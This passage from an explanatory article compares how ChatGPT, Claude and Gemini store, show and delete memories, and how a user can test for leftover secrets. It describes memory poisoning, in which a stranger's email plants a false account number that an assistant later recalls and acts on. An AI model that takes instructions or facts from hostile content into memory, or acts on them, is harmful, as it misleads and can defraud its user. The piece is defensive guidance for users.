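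Finally, she has to test the result in a new session. ChatGPT's temporary chats are useful here because, according to OpenAI, they can use existing memories but do not create or change any. She could ask who receives the weekly cost summary, then ask for a draft while sending is still blocked. She should read the whole reply, because Saleh and colleagues found that an automatic test can record a failure even though the model has revealed the secret, if the secret is in the wrong format.

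Even if the assistant's answer doesn't reveal the text, the text may still be stored. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an assistant using its normal search revealed the secret in only 4.2% of cases, but the surviving messages were enough to work it out in 54.2%. A differently worded question might bring up the text later, so Ruth should also search the stores directly. She should repeat the test after a week or so, because Google says that deleting an email or photo may not affect Gemini's answers until days later.

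### Controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Each of the three assistants lets users view and change at least part of the content it stores. The table is based on the vendors' documentation, and some controls depend on the user's plan or region.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | A summary that may omit details, and the sources of some answers | A list of topics that the user can open and read, and links to earlier chats that Claude refers to | A summary of what Gemini has understood about the user |
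| What the user can change | Correct or delete entries, or turn memory off | Edit or delete topics, or pause or reset memory | Add, correct or delete information, or turn memory off |
| Chats that stay out of memory | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |
| Effect of deleting a chat | A separate saved memory may remain | Memories from the chat remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers |

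Claude's behaviour has changed here. In the older version of its memory, deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary.

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is easy to misread because it reduces later references to a piece of information without deleting its source. OpenAI says it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Google tells users who want to remove information Gemini learned from a connected app to disconnect the app and delete the chats that contain the information. If they do only one, Gemini may find the information again in the old chats or the app. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, separately from the user's account.

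By default, Claude does not save information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics to memory, so it should not remember Ruth's clinic appointments unless she turns this kind of saving on. If she does, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something on such a topic. It would show no notice when saving a new address for the accountant, because that is not sensitive.

These documents don't describe any setting that stops the assistant from saving memories after it reads a stranger's email, or from sending messages after it recalls a memory from such an email. A user who wants that protection has to approximate it with separate chats, connectors with narrower access, and approval for every outgoing message.

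### Whether a visible record helps

ChatGPT's list of sources comes closest to a provenance record for ordinary users. It appears below an answer and can include the past chat, saved memory, file or connected email that contributed to it. If the sources for Friday's payment list showed that the supplier's account number came from an email in March, Ruth could open that email and check the sender. OpenAI warns that the sources shown may not include every factor that shaped an answer. For the project notes, they would probably lead her to her own file, where the stranger's name no longer appears.

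A memory list has a different weakness in that the user has to remember to check it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* notes that correcting one entry corrects every later conversation, both in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks. A false entry likewise affects all of those conversations until someone notices it. Firms can't rely on their administrators to catch false entries, since owners of business accounts cannot view members' individual memories and Claude does not log members' changes to them.

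The benchmarks are weak evidence of how many people would notice, because WhisperBench, *Trojan Hippo Bench* and *MemSecBench* all used simulated users. A real user might skim a reply that mentions the save, or mistake the new account number for a routine update. Ruth is most likely to notice if the assistant shows her the old number, the new one and who sent the change just before she pays.
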